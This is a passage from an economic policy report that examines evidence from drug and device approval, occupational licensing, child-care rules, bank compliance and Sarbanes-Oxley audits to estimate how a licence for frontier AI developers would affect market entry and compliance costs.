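Approval can also help a newcomer, since a hospital has little reason to trust a company it has never heard of. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared device rules in Europe and the United States and found that the stricter American testing made entry slower and more expensive but gave buyers valuable information. In their model, American policy was close to optimal, and Europe would have gained from more testing. The cost of approval evidently outweighed any such help for Rogers's devices, but doctors had used most of those types for years and knew what to expect.

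### The first device of its kind

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a given kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the devices that followed it, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Her sample covered first entrants from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). She estimated that the delay accounts for more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. It also uses up 16 to 21% of the time the first company can expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

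Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell when the FDA published objective guidelines on what a company had to show. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from companies and reviewers working out what evidence would be enough.

Small companies were less likely to be first in a new device market. Stern considers this consistent with the approval delay being more expensive for companies that are short of money, but small companies might have held back for other reasons, such as the cost of persuading doctors to try something new.

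### Small companies came back, with large partners

The drug industry today looks very different from the one Thomas described. In *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021), the Congressional Budget Office reported that companies with annual revenue below $500 million accounted for more than 70% of the nearly 3,000 drugs then in phase 3 trials. Companies with revenue of at least $1 billion had initiated only about 20%. But these large companies accounted for more than half of the new drugs approved since 2009, while companies with revenue below $100 million had developed about a third.

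Part of the gap is due to timing, because the first figures cover drugs in development and the second cover a decade of approvals. Much of the rest reflects a division of labour between small and large companies. A biotechnology start-up, often founded on university research, uses venture capital to take a drug through the cheaper early stages. It then either sells itself to a large company or licenses the drug to one in return for an initial payment, further payments as the drug passes each stage, and a share of sales. BioNTech, the German company behind one of the main Covid-19 vaccines, followed this route in 2020. Pfizer paid it $185 million upfront, partly for shares, and initially covered the development costs, including those of a trial with about 44,000 participants.

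The barrier for small drug companies has moved to the late trials. Starting a company became easier as biology advanced and venture capital grew, but late trials are as demanding as ever, and a small company often needs a large one to pay for them. How much the small company gives up depends on how many large companies want its drug. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of approval, would be worth $1 billion if approved, and needs a $200 million trial. After subtracting its cost, the trial is worth $100 million on average. A start-up that can't raise $200 million gets nothing on its own. If several large companies want the drug, they may bid close to $100 million for it. If only one does and the two sides split the gain, the start-up gets $50 million. In either case the trial goes ahead, which is what matters most to patients, but the large companies keep their hold on sales.

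### How far the comparison holds for AI

The drug evidence comes from rules that roughly doubled the cost of a product. In the Cournot model described earlier, doubling the cost of entry reduces the number of firms from nine to about six, while adding 5% reduces it by about a quarter of one firm. If safety conditions add only a few percent to the cost of a frontier AI model, the drug evidence will greatly overstate how many developers a licence would keep out. It may still be a good guide to which developers would drop out first, namely those with little money and no experience of the regulator.

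A drug company also has longer to benefit from approval, because it wins approval once and may then sell the drug under patent for ten years or more. A leading AI model can be out of date within a year. If a licence required a new assessment for each model, the developer would have to pay again each time, and a delay as long as the one Stern measured could use up much of a model's useful life. Longer reviews also reduce the time left to sell a medical product under patent, because patents run from the date of filing. The law can restore some of the lost time for drugs but not for devices in Europe, as *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* points out. An AI developer usually has no comparable patent to extend.

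The lack of patents also makes it harder for a small AI developer to sell its work the way biotechnology start-ups do. A start-up with a patented drug can show it to possible buyers without losing it. An AI start-up's most valuable asset may be a training method, which a buyer could copy after hearing it explained or acquire by hiring the people who know it. A biotechnology company also has something to sell before the most expensive trials begin, but a compute licence would apply before an AI developer had trained its large model. The developer would have to sell based on results from smaller models.

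In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Inflection then stopped competing at the frontier, whereas a biotechnology company that licenses one drug can use the money to develop the next. This kind of deal therefore harms competition more in AI than in biotechnology.

Rogers's results are the hardest to apply to AI, because the FDA relaxed its rules for devices after long experience with them, and no regulator has comparable experience with frontier AI models. He estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II makes it less safe unless it has already been on the market for about 30 years.

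In AI, by contrast, the delays Stern found may fall mostly on the largest laboratories, which usually build the first model with a given dangerous capability and would have to wait while the regulator worked out how to test for it. A smaller developer that reached the same capability a year later could use the existing tests, if the regulator had published them. A small company with an unusual design could still be delayed, because those tests might not fit its model.

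## What does occupational licensing show about entry, prices and quality?

An occupational licence covers the person who does the work, so a licensed electrician can wire any number of houses. The FDA, by contrast, approves each product separately. An AI regulator could license the developer once or require a new licence for each model.

About one in five American workers holds an occupational licence, according to *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022). States issue most of these licences and often differ on which jobs require one. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but neighbouring Wisconsin does not. Economists can therefore compare the same job with and without a licensing requirement.

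### What newcomers pay and veterans don't

A newcomer to a licensed occupation usually has to pay a fee, pass an exam and complete some training. An American tractor-trailer driver has to pass a medical exam, a knowledge test and a road test. An aspiring electrician faces several years of classes and apprenticeship. Most of the burden is time, and Kleiner and Soltas model a licence as a delay before someone can start work. The delay is the same for a person who plans to work ten hours a week as for one who plans to work fifty, so it is a fixed cost. It is also a sunk cost, because people can't sell their training when they leave the occupation.

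When a state first licenses a trade, it often exempts people who already practise it, which is called *grandfathering*. This is understandable, because a new exam could end the career of someone who has worked for twenty years. The exemption also wins over the people most likely to oppose the law. But newcomers then bear the whole cost of licensing, while everyone in the trade benefits from the higher pay that results when fewer people enter.

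Suppose the training for a licence costs a newcomer $50,000 in fees and lost earnings. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that higher wages make up for about 60% of the cost of training, or $30,000 here. The newcomer is $20,000 worse off than without the licence, so only people with a strong preference for the trade will still enter. A worker already in the trade who is exempt from the training pays nothing and could gain up to $30,000. The actual gain would be smaller because older workers have fewer years left to earn the higher wage, and the wage rises only gradually as people retire and fewer newcomers replace them. Kleiner and Soltas note that such exemptions would explain why existing workers often support licensing even though it makes workers worse off on average.

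Exemptions for existing workers also weaken the safety case for a licence. If untrained workers are dangerous, these exemptions allow the danger to continue until those workers retire.

### The same job in different states

*How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2018) compares neighbouring counties across state borders where only one of the two states licensed an occupation. Neighbouring counties tend to have similar economies, so a difference in the number of workers in that occupation is more likely to come from the licence. The paper measures each occupation's share of local workers relative to the share who were schoolteachers, and adjusts for wages.

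They found that licensing reduced the supply of workers by about 16 to 18% when they compared whole states, and by about 24% when they compared border counties. (They report 17 to 19% and 27% because they read differences in logarithms as percentages.) The border result hardly changed when they replaced teachers with managers or other occupations, but it comes from only 17 states and the District of Columbia.

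A border comparison can also exaggerate how many people a licence keeps out of a trade. If two neighbouring counties have 100 opticians each, and 12 move from one to the other to avoid a new licence, the licensed county will have 21% fewer opticians than its neighbour, although nobody has left the trade. Businesses do seem to respond this way. *Occupational Licensing Effects on Firm Entry and Employment* (2020) finds that firms are more likely to enter on the cheaper side of a state border when the gap in licensing costs is wider. An AI developer might also move abroad to avoid needing a licence to train models, though this would not help if the licence also covered sales to American customers.

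Kleiner and Soltas used nationwide data on about 625,000 workers between 2015 and 2018. They compared the share of licensed workers in each occupation and state with the share one would expect from that occupation in other states and from other occupations in the same state. They estimate that licensing all workers in an occupation, rather than none, raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cuts employment by 29%. They think these figures are modestly too high, because some licensed workers say in the survey that they have no licence. This pattern of fewer suppliers who each do more resembles the one Corchón and Fradera proved for firms facing a higher fixed cost.

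Kleiner and Soltas infer from spending that customers are willing to pay more for a licensed worker, which offsets about 80% of the price increase from licensing. Overall, licensing still reduces the value that workers and customers gain from an occupation by about 12%, and workers bear 70% of that loss.

That estimate applies to occupations that only some states license. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers valued licences more in occupations that more states license. By extrapolation, they calculate that in jobs every state licenses, such as medicine, a licence raises what customers are willing to pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. They also assume that the work harms only the customer. This is a reasonable simplification for opticians, but proposals for AI licensing are mainly about harm to people who never bought the product.

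### Home repairs bought online

Customer reviews measure quality more directly than willingness to pay does. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) uses reviews from a website where customers hire people for home improvements. Its data include more than a million requests that customers posted in 2015, according to *Research*, an article in the building trade publication JLC.

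One study examined a website where customers hire professionals and can see their licences once the site has verified them. Chance differences in when a licence appeared showed that it had little effect on whom customers hired compared with prices and reviews, and a separate survey of consumers gave the same result. States and occupations with stricter licensing had less competition and higher prices, but customers there gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again.

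For ordinary quality, this is fairly damaging to the case for licensing. Reviews may already give customers much of the information a licence would, and the 2024 version of the paper by Farronato and colleagues reports some evidence that customers treat the two as substitutes. But customers can review only what they notice. They can tell whether a new socket works, but probably not whether the wiring behind it will start a fire in ten years. Similarly, users of an AI model can judge whether its answers are useful, but not whether a thief could steal its weights.

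### Child-care centres

Child-care centres resemble AI developers more closely than individual tradesmen do, because they are businesses with premises, staff and competitors. American states set minimum standards for these centres, including limits on the number of children per adult. *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* (Hotz and Xiao, 2011) examines how these standards affect the number of centres and the quality of their care.

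Hotz and Xiao describe the data in an earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standards on Firm Entry* (2006). They combined census records of service businesses with each state's rules and with the accreditation records of a national association for the education of young children. Accreditation is voluntary, so it measures quality separately from compliance with the law.

States don't tighten their rules at random. If more mothers take jobs, a state may get both more childcare centres and more pressure to regulate them, and a simple comparison would then make it look as if strict rules attract centres. Hotz and Xiao controlled for fixed differences between states and for changes common to all of them. Where they could, they also followed the same centre over time, which matters because average quality can rise without any centre improving if the worst ones close.

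They found that regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in lower-income areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in higher-income ones. In the earlier version, they also found that fewer new centres opened when states required more staff per child.

The Cournot model from earlier in the report helps explain the difference between rich and poor areas. Suppose each carer costs $40,000 a year and a state lowers the limit from five infants per carer to four. Staff costs per infant rise from $8,000 to $10,000, and with $2,000 for food and supplies, the total rises from $10,000 to $12,000. Suppose also that each centre has fixed costs of $100,000 a year, and that each extra place in an area lowers the price by $40. The areas differ only in the lowest price at which no parent would buy a place.

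| Area | Price at which nobody buys | Centres before | Centres after | Places before | Places after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off | $20,000 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 150 |
| Poorer | $14,000 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The rule raises costs by the same amount in both areas. The better-off area loses one centre in four and gets more staff per child in the others. The poorer area loses its only centre because parents there can't pay enough to cover the increase.

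Average quality figures for childcare centres leave out the children who no longer attend one. Relatives or neighbours will look after some of them instead, often outside the rules for centres. If that care is worse than the lost centre's, the stricter standard has made those children less safe. An AI licence could have a similar effect if it raised prices or removed cheap models from the market, because some customers would turn to unlicensed models, including open-weight ones stripped of their safeguards.

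The study is a better guide to how regulation affects small markets than to how it affects small firms, because a staffing ratio is mainly a variable cost. A centre with 200 infants needs ten times as many carers as one with 20. Requiring a centre's director to have a particular qualification would be closer to a fixed cost. For AI, the finding about poorer areas suggests that a licence could stop someone from training a large model for a language with few speakers well before it affected the number of companies selling general-purpose chatbots.

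### Midwives and mothers' deaths

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from the early twentieth century, when American women usually gave birth at home with either a doctor or a midwife. Puerperal fever, an infection that attendants often carried on their hands, caused nearly half of all deaths from childbirth. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers 1900 to 1940, when 22 states required midwives to hold a licence, and includes death records from before and after the law for 18 of those states.

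Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8%, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 births. Midwives attended perhaps 40% of births before the First World War, so if all of the improvement came from those births, the death rate among their patients fell by about 18%. Maternal deaths had not been falling faster in the states that passed licensing laws before the laws took effect. If better general hygiene were the real cause, one would also expect fewer deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, but the laws did not coincide with fewer deaths from either.

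The requirements were often light. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get a licence after a public health nurse or county health officer gave her basic instruction in cleanliness, leaving a normal birth alone and knowing when to call a doctor. Even these laws reduced deaths by about 5%. The effect was clearest in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly.

Anderson and colleagues found no significant change in the number of professional midwives. Licensing may still have been a barrier to entry, because the census probably missed many of the untrained women who helped at one or two births a year, and they were the most likely to stop.

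Doctors competed with midwives for patients and led the campaign against them, blaming them for puerperal fever. Yet studies from the time found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. Stigler's theory fits the doctors' behaviour well, but the licensing laws they backed still saved lives. Similarly, a large AI company's support for licensing is weak evidence of whether licensing would make AI safer.

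Later changes to licensing have done less for health. Anderson and colleagues cite Kleiner and Kudrle, who found that air force recruits from the states with the strictest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits, though basic dental work there appeared to cost more. The early midwifery laws had the advantage of starting from no regulation. The main danger was also well understood, patients could not easily judge it themselves, and a nurse could teach the remedy cheaply.

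Some AI safety conditions have similar advantages. Security specialists already know many ways to protect valuable files from theft, and a small laboratory may not have adopted them. Preventing loss of control over a highly capable model is harder because no remedy is as well tested as hand washing. A licence that required expensive work on that problem could keep developers out without making the remaining ones much safer.

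A licence can also make entry easier if it replaces a ban or an unclear legal position. Kiser (2024) found that home births rose by 20 to 30% when American states licensed midwives who were not nurses, and found little evidence of any effect on health. A small AI developer might prefer a licence with published conditions to the case-by-case restrictions that the American government imposed in June 2026.

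### From electricians to AI laboratories

Blair and Chung's 27% and Kleiner and Soltas's 29% cannot be used to forecast how many AI developers a licence would keep out. Training is a large part of the cost of entering many trades, so if compliance were a small part of an AI developer's budget, these figures would probably be too high, as would those for drug approval.

But these studies also don't measure the main advantage of large firms, which is that they can spread the cost of a licence over more customers. A large AI developer can serve a thousand times as many customers as a rival, which an electrician can't do, and Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensed workers work only 3% more hours. Occupational licensing is therefore good evidence that entry costs reduce the number of suppliers, but poor evidence of how much they favour large suppliers over small ones.

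Exemptions have a more direct parallel in AI, though their effect would depend on what the law exempted. An exemption for models already on sale would lose most of its value within a year or two, as newer models replaced them. An exemption for existing developers could last as long as the companies did, like a veteran midwife's right to keep practising. Anthropic's June framework leaves less room for exempting existing models, because its risk reports would cover all of a developer's models, old and new.

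A regulator could also unintentionally exempt the leading laboratories by basing its standards on what they already do. They would comply at almost no extra cost, while a newcomer would have to build the same systems from scratch. Giving every developer the same deadline would not remove that advantage. To do that, the regulator would have to specify the result it wanted, such as weights that a given kind of attacker can't steal, and let smaller developers find cheaper ways to achieve it.

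## What did compliance costs do to small banks and small listed companies?

A bank, like an AI developer under a licence, needs the government's permission to start and answers to supervisors afterwards. American regulators have asked banks directly what they spend on compliance, so economists don't have to infer the cost from wages or product launches, as they do for licensed trades and drugs. For listed companies, some duties begin at an exact size, and economists can get an idea of what those duties cost from the number of companies that stay just below it.

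### What small banks spend

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, has surveyed community banks every year since 2014. Community banks are mostly local banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016) compares the compliance costs that banks reported in the survey for 2014 with their noninterest expenses, which include salaries and other running costs but not interest paid to depositors. It covers 469 of the 974 banks that responded, all of them commercial banks of the right size with usable figures.

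Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7% of their noninterest expenses. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1.8 million, or 2.9%. In every size group, staff accounted for more than 60% of the total.

These averages imply noninterest expenses of about $1.9 million for the smaller banks and $62 million for the larger ones. A straight line through the two points gives a rough estimate of a fixed cost of about $113,000 a year, plus a variable cost of 2.7% of noninterest expenses. The fixed part would then make up about 69% of compliance spending at the smaller banks but only 6% at the larger ones. Two points can't show whether the true relationship is a straight line, but they suggest that much of a bank's compliance cost grows with its size.

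In later data, the smallest banks' compliance burden was about twice that of larger banks, rather than three times. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* says that compliance took nearly 10% of noninterest expenses at the smallest banks and just over 5% at those with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets, based on more than 1,000 responses from 2014 to 2016.

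*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) compared the smallest quarter of banks with the largest quarter in each survey from 2015 to 2024. In 2024, banks in the smallest quarter each had less than $188 million in assets, and those in the largest each had more than $922 million. Between 370 and 606 banks answered each year, about a tenth of the industry. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly averages for the share of each expense that banks attributed to compliance.

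| Expense | Smallest quarter of banks | Largest quarter of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |

Small banks reported a higher share for every expense in every year, although the difference for legal costs was statistically significant only in 2017. The difference was largest for consulting, perhaps because small banks hire consultants for work that larger banks give to their own compliance staff.

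CSBS (2025) received 268 responses to its 2025 survey and did not split the results by bank size. On average, banks attributed 36% of their accounting and auditing costs, 29% of their consulting costs and 13% of their personnel costs to compliance. Regulation nearly tied for first among their external concerns in 2024 but ranked sixth in 2025, behind concerns such as interest margins and the cost of technology. In CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), interest margins and deposit growth again led the list.

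All these figures come from banks that volunteered and estimated their own costs, and banks that want lighter regulation have a reason to estimate high. If every bank exaggerated by the same percentage, the ratio between small and large banks would still be right. The ratio would be too high if small banks exaggerated more, which is possible because they have the most to gain from an exemption.

Large banks spent less on compliance relative to their size, but Dahl, Meyer and Neely found no sign that they did so by complying less well. They checked confidential ratings in which supervisors judge how well a bank's managers control risk and follow the law, and the proportion of banks with the best rating tended to rise with size.

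Across American firms in general, Trebbi and colleagues found that the smallest have low compliance costs, probably because many rules exempt them. But even the smallest bank needs a charter (a bank's licence) and has a supervisor. An AI licence without exemptions would probably produce a pattern more like that of banks.

### Why so few new banks opened after 2008

A heavier burden on small banks does not necessarily stop new ones from opening. Investors started an average of more than 130 new banks a year in the United States from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large package of financial rules responding to the 2008 crisis, in July 2010, and some politicians blamed regulation for the decline.

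The official fee for a new bank charter, $3,000 in the median state, was not the obstacle. The median state also required $1.5 million in starting capital, but most of that isn't a compliance cost, because a bank can lend out its capital and its owners may get the money back if they close it. Regulators also tightened other conditions. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, extended the period for which a new bank must keep to its approved business plan from three years to seven.

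But the economy was also weak, and interest rates were close to zero. Low rates are especially hard on new banks, which have no older loans at higher rates and keep much of their money in short-term deposits with other banks. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) tried to separate these causes by estimating how the chance of a new bank opening in a county depended on interest rates and on local conditions such as population, income, unemployment and unpaid debts. They also included a variable for the period from 2010 onward to capture anything that changed after the crisis, including regulation.

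They then used the model to predict how many banks would have opened under different combinations of conditions:

| Economic conditions | Post-2010 change included? | Predicted new banks a year | Fall from 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | No | 136 | – |
| 2013 | No | 34 | 75% |
| 2006 | Yes | 9 | 94% |

Low interest rates and weak demand would therefore have prevented about three quarters of new banks without a change in regulation. The post-2010 change in regulation could have prevented 94% without a weak economy. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many investors had both reasons not to open a bank.

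But the post-2010 variable covers everything that changed at about that time. Investors may have become more wary of banks, or near-zero rates may have done more harm than the model allows for. Adams and Gramlich conclude that the effect of regulation could be anywhere from nothing to almost 94%. Even at the upper end, regulation would have prevented only about 34 new banks a year under 2013 economic conditions, because the model predicts that no more than that would have opened without it.

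Other evidence in the paper suggests that regulation was not the only cause. Existing banks opened far fewer branches in new areas after the crisis, and rules that applied only to new banks can't explain that. Running costs did not obviously rise as a share of assets, though this measure would not include the cost of rules that stopped a bank from making profitable loans.

A test came later, when the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by July 2023, yet only nine new banks opened in 2023. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) attributes this mainly to technology. Existing banks can now serve distant customers online, so fewer places remain where a new local bank would face little competition.

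They modelled the number of new banks in each year from 1960 to 2023. To measure regulation, they used the average starting capital of new banks and the number of pages in the *Federal Register*, where the American government publishes its rules. For 2023 the model predicts 16 new banks. A large reduction in both measures (one standard deviation each) would add about 13, which would still leave the total far below the 185 a year that opened on average from 1960 to 2006. (The article's conclusion says five or six, but its separate estimates for the two measures imply 13.)

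Their case for technology is plausible but not very strong. The study has only 64 yearly observations, and spending on information technology, its main measure of technology, rose through most of the period. The estimated effect of technology could therefore include the effects of anything else that grew steadily, including banking rules that the page count measures badly. When the researchers added a measure of how many customers bank online, the effect of technology spending was no longer statistically significant. Regulation probably deterred some new banks after 2008, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

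### An outside check on a company's own assessment

The accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 concerns internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as not letting the same employee approve a payment and record it. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine them and report on the managers' assessment. AI proposals that require a developer to write a risk report and an independent evaluator to review it have much the same structure.

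Large companies had to comply with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) from 2004, but companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million were allowed to wait. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this difference to separate the law's effect from other changes that affected all companies. He found that Section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but that compliance was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small firms.

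Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, have since exempted more companies from the outside audit of controls, though not from the managers' own assessment:

- In 2010 Congress made the exemption permanent for companies with a float below $75 million.
- In 2012 the JOBS Act exempted "emerging growth companies", newly listed firms with annual revenue below a limit that is now $1.235 billion, for up to five years.
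- In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with a float of up to $700 million and revenue below $100 million. This helped biotechnology firms that spend years developing a product before they sell anything.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much broader exemption. Only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row would still need the audit, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The proposal would exempt about 81% of listed companies, which account for only 6.5% of total public float, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. When a few firms make up most of a market, regulators can exempt most companies and still cover most of the money at risk.

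The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied companies that lost their exemption from Section 404(b). *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports that the median company's total audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year it lost the exemption, and then roughly levelled off. The sample had only 96 companies, and GAO warns against applying the result to all listed firms. The fee also excludes the time a company's staff spend answering the auditor's questions.

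GAO found some evidence that the audits are useful. It examined 100 cases in which companies had to correct their published accounts. Among the exempt companies, 41 of 56 (73%) admitted to ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 26 of 44 (59%) among the others. With samples this small, the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Estimating the cost from companies that stay small

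Comparing companies above and below a threshold can mislead if companies choose which side to be on. Those that would find an audit most expensive have the strongest reason to stay below, so those above may be the ones that can comply cheaply. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu used these choices to measure the cost, as they describe in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

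Their method uses *bunching*, the crowding of firms just below a threshold at which heavier rules begin. It works in five steps:

1. Count the companies at each size in years when no rule applied at the threshold.
2. Count them again in years when the rule applied. The extra companies just below the threshold are probably there to avoid it.
3. Use the number of extra companies to find the *marginal firm*, the largest one that still finds it worthwhile to stay below. A slightly larger firm would rather comply.
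4. Estimate, with a model of how companies raise money, what the marginal firm loses by keeping its float below the size it would otherwise choose.
5. Treat that loss as the cost of the rule. The marginal firm is indifferent between staying small and complying, so the two must cost it the same.

Suppose that without a rule there would be ten companies for every $1 million of float around the $75 million threshold, and that the rule produces 30 extra companies just below it. Those 30 would otherwise have had floats between $75 million and $78 million, so the marginal firm is the one that would have had $78 million. If keeping its float $3 million lower costs that firm $100,000 a year, the rule must cost it about the same. In practice, companies don't cluster so neatly below the threshold, because a company's float moves with its share price. The researchers used a version of the method that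 allows for this.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu found significant bunching at three thresholds in the years when rules applied there, and none in other years. The table gives their estimates for the marginal firm. EBITDA is profit before deducting interest, tax and the declining value of assets.

| Float threshold | What changes above it | Cost a year | Share of EBITDA | Lifetime cost as share of firm value |
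|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure of finances, executive pay and ownership | $26,000 | 7.8% | 0.62% |
| $75 million | Section 404 | $122,000 | 1.3% | 0.73% |
| $700 million | Loss of emerging growth status | $743,000 | 2.4% | 0.8% |

The rows can't show how the cost of one rule changes with company size, because different duties begin at each threshold. But the estimates are a check on what companies say about their costs, and they are 10 to 70% lower than those from surveys and earlier studies. Ewens and colleagues say this is because companies exaggerate in surveys and because bunching measures the net cost, after subtracting any benefit to the company, such as cheaper finance from investors who trust its accounts.

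Alvero, Ando and Xiao had already applied the approach to banks in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2019). Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a bank that reached $10 billion in assets faced yearly tests of whether it could survive a recession, supervision by a new consumer protection agency and a limit on the fees it could charge shops for debit card payments. They found that the rules cost banks a substantial amount, but much less than banks reported. Because all of these rules applied from $10 billion, bunching there can't separate the cost of the tests from the revenue lost to the fee limit.

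### Fewer companies joined the stock market, but few left

Ewens and colleagues also applied their estimates to 10,877 private companies with venture capital funding. Removing all the regulatory costs they measured would have raised these companies' average likelihood of listing on the stock market from 2.47% to 3.72%. They calculate that without the JOBS Act's exemptions, 145 fewer companies would have listed between 2012 and 2018.

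The same costs had no significant effect on whether listed companies went private. The researchers think this is because much of the spending is a sunk cost, which matters only to companies that haven't listed yet. A company that doesn't list can usually stay private, so the listing figures measure how many firms avoided the rules rather than how many were never founded.

Thresholds also change how companies near them behave. Between 2003 and 2006, some companies kept their float below $75 million by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and publishing more bad news about themselves. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) describes another likely effect. Issuing new shares raises a company's float but borrowing doesn't, so a small company near the threshold has a reason to borrow even when selling shares would suit it better. An exemption for small companies can therefore discourage them from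 growing, and AI developers near a compute threshold might respond the same way.

### If fewer AI laboratories start after a licence

Economists still can't settle the dispute about banks because the crisis, near-zero interest rates and the new rules all arrived within about two years. A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. The cost of training a leading model may keep rising whether or not the government requires a licence. If the number of new frontier laboratories then falls, critics will blame the licence, while its supporters will blame the price of chips.

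A regulator could make the effect of an AI licence easier to measure by introducing the most expensive duties at different times for different groups of developers, so that researchers could compare the groups, as Iliev did with listed companies. It could also collect figures on compliance spending by size of developer from the first year, and check them against what independent evaluators charge. Audit fees are useful because listed companies have to publish them, whereas no outsider can check a bank manager's estimate of the staff time spent on compliance.

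## What would each condition of an AI licence cost?

Most published cost figures for AI safety duties are forecasts made before the rules took effect, and several came from campaigners for or against those rules. The forecasts cover paperwork and testing far better than security, which is probably the most expensive duty. Some costs are fixed, some rise with the number of models a developer releases, and some rise with the size of its models, data centres and staff.

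### What the European rules would cost

In 2021 the European Commission estimated the cost of complying with its proposed AI Act for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The estimate did not cover large general-purpose models. The Commission put technical documentation at roughly €20,000 to €30,000 per system, according to The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). A quality management system, the written procedures a company follows when it designs and tests its products, would cost about €330,000. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) reports that the Commission's researchers estimated compliance costs of €29,277 a year for a product that costs €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost.

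According to *The AI Act* (2022) by the consultancy Intellera, the Commission calculated compliance costs as a constant proportion of the value of the whole AI market. That method gives large and small companies the same burden per euro of sales, so it can't show how much of the cost is fixed. Intellera instead modelled a company with 150 employees and an annual AI research budget of about €3.4 million. The €330,000 quality system alone would equal about a tenth of that budget.

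The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost for general-purpose models. It used a June 2023 draft from the European Parliament, which it considered the most demanding version then under negotiation. "Investment" in the table means chips, other hardware, energy and a year of staff costs.

| Training compute | Internal tests | External evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total | Share of investment |
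|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

Compute rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but the total cost rises by only 72%. If that is right, compliance is close to a fixed cost for each model. But the pattern comes from assumptions rather than measurement. The Future Society assumed that internal tests take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute, and that documents cost the same for every model.

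The estimate leaves out the cost of security, although the draft required appropriate security. It also counts only work beyond the safety testing that leading laboratories already did in 2023, so a newcomer without a testing team would pay more. The investment figure includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model, so the shares would be higher if measured against the cost of a single training run.

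### Hours of paperwork

American estimates usually count hours. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed quarterly reports from any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a very large computing cluster. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the hours by 15 to get 333 per company. With five companies it would be 1,000 each. Companies would have had to describe their safety tests and security measures, but the estimate did not include carrying them out. Trade associations told the department that even the reporting would take much longer. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

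Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, later asked several chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, and estimate the hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their answers, reported in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At $56.40 an hour, a blend of clerical, compliance and legal wages that he takes from a Californian study, the lowest first-year estimate comes to about $60,000. At $148 an hour, a market rate for cybersecurity consultants, the highest comes to about $416,000.

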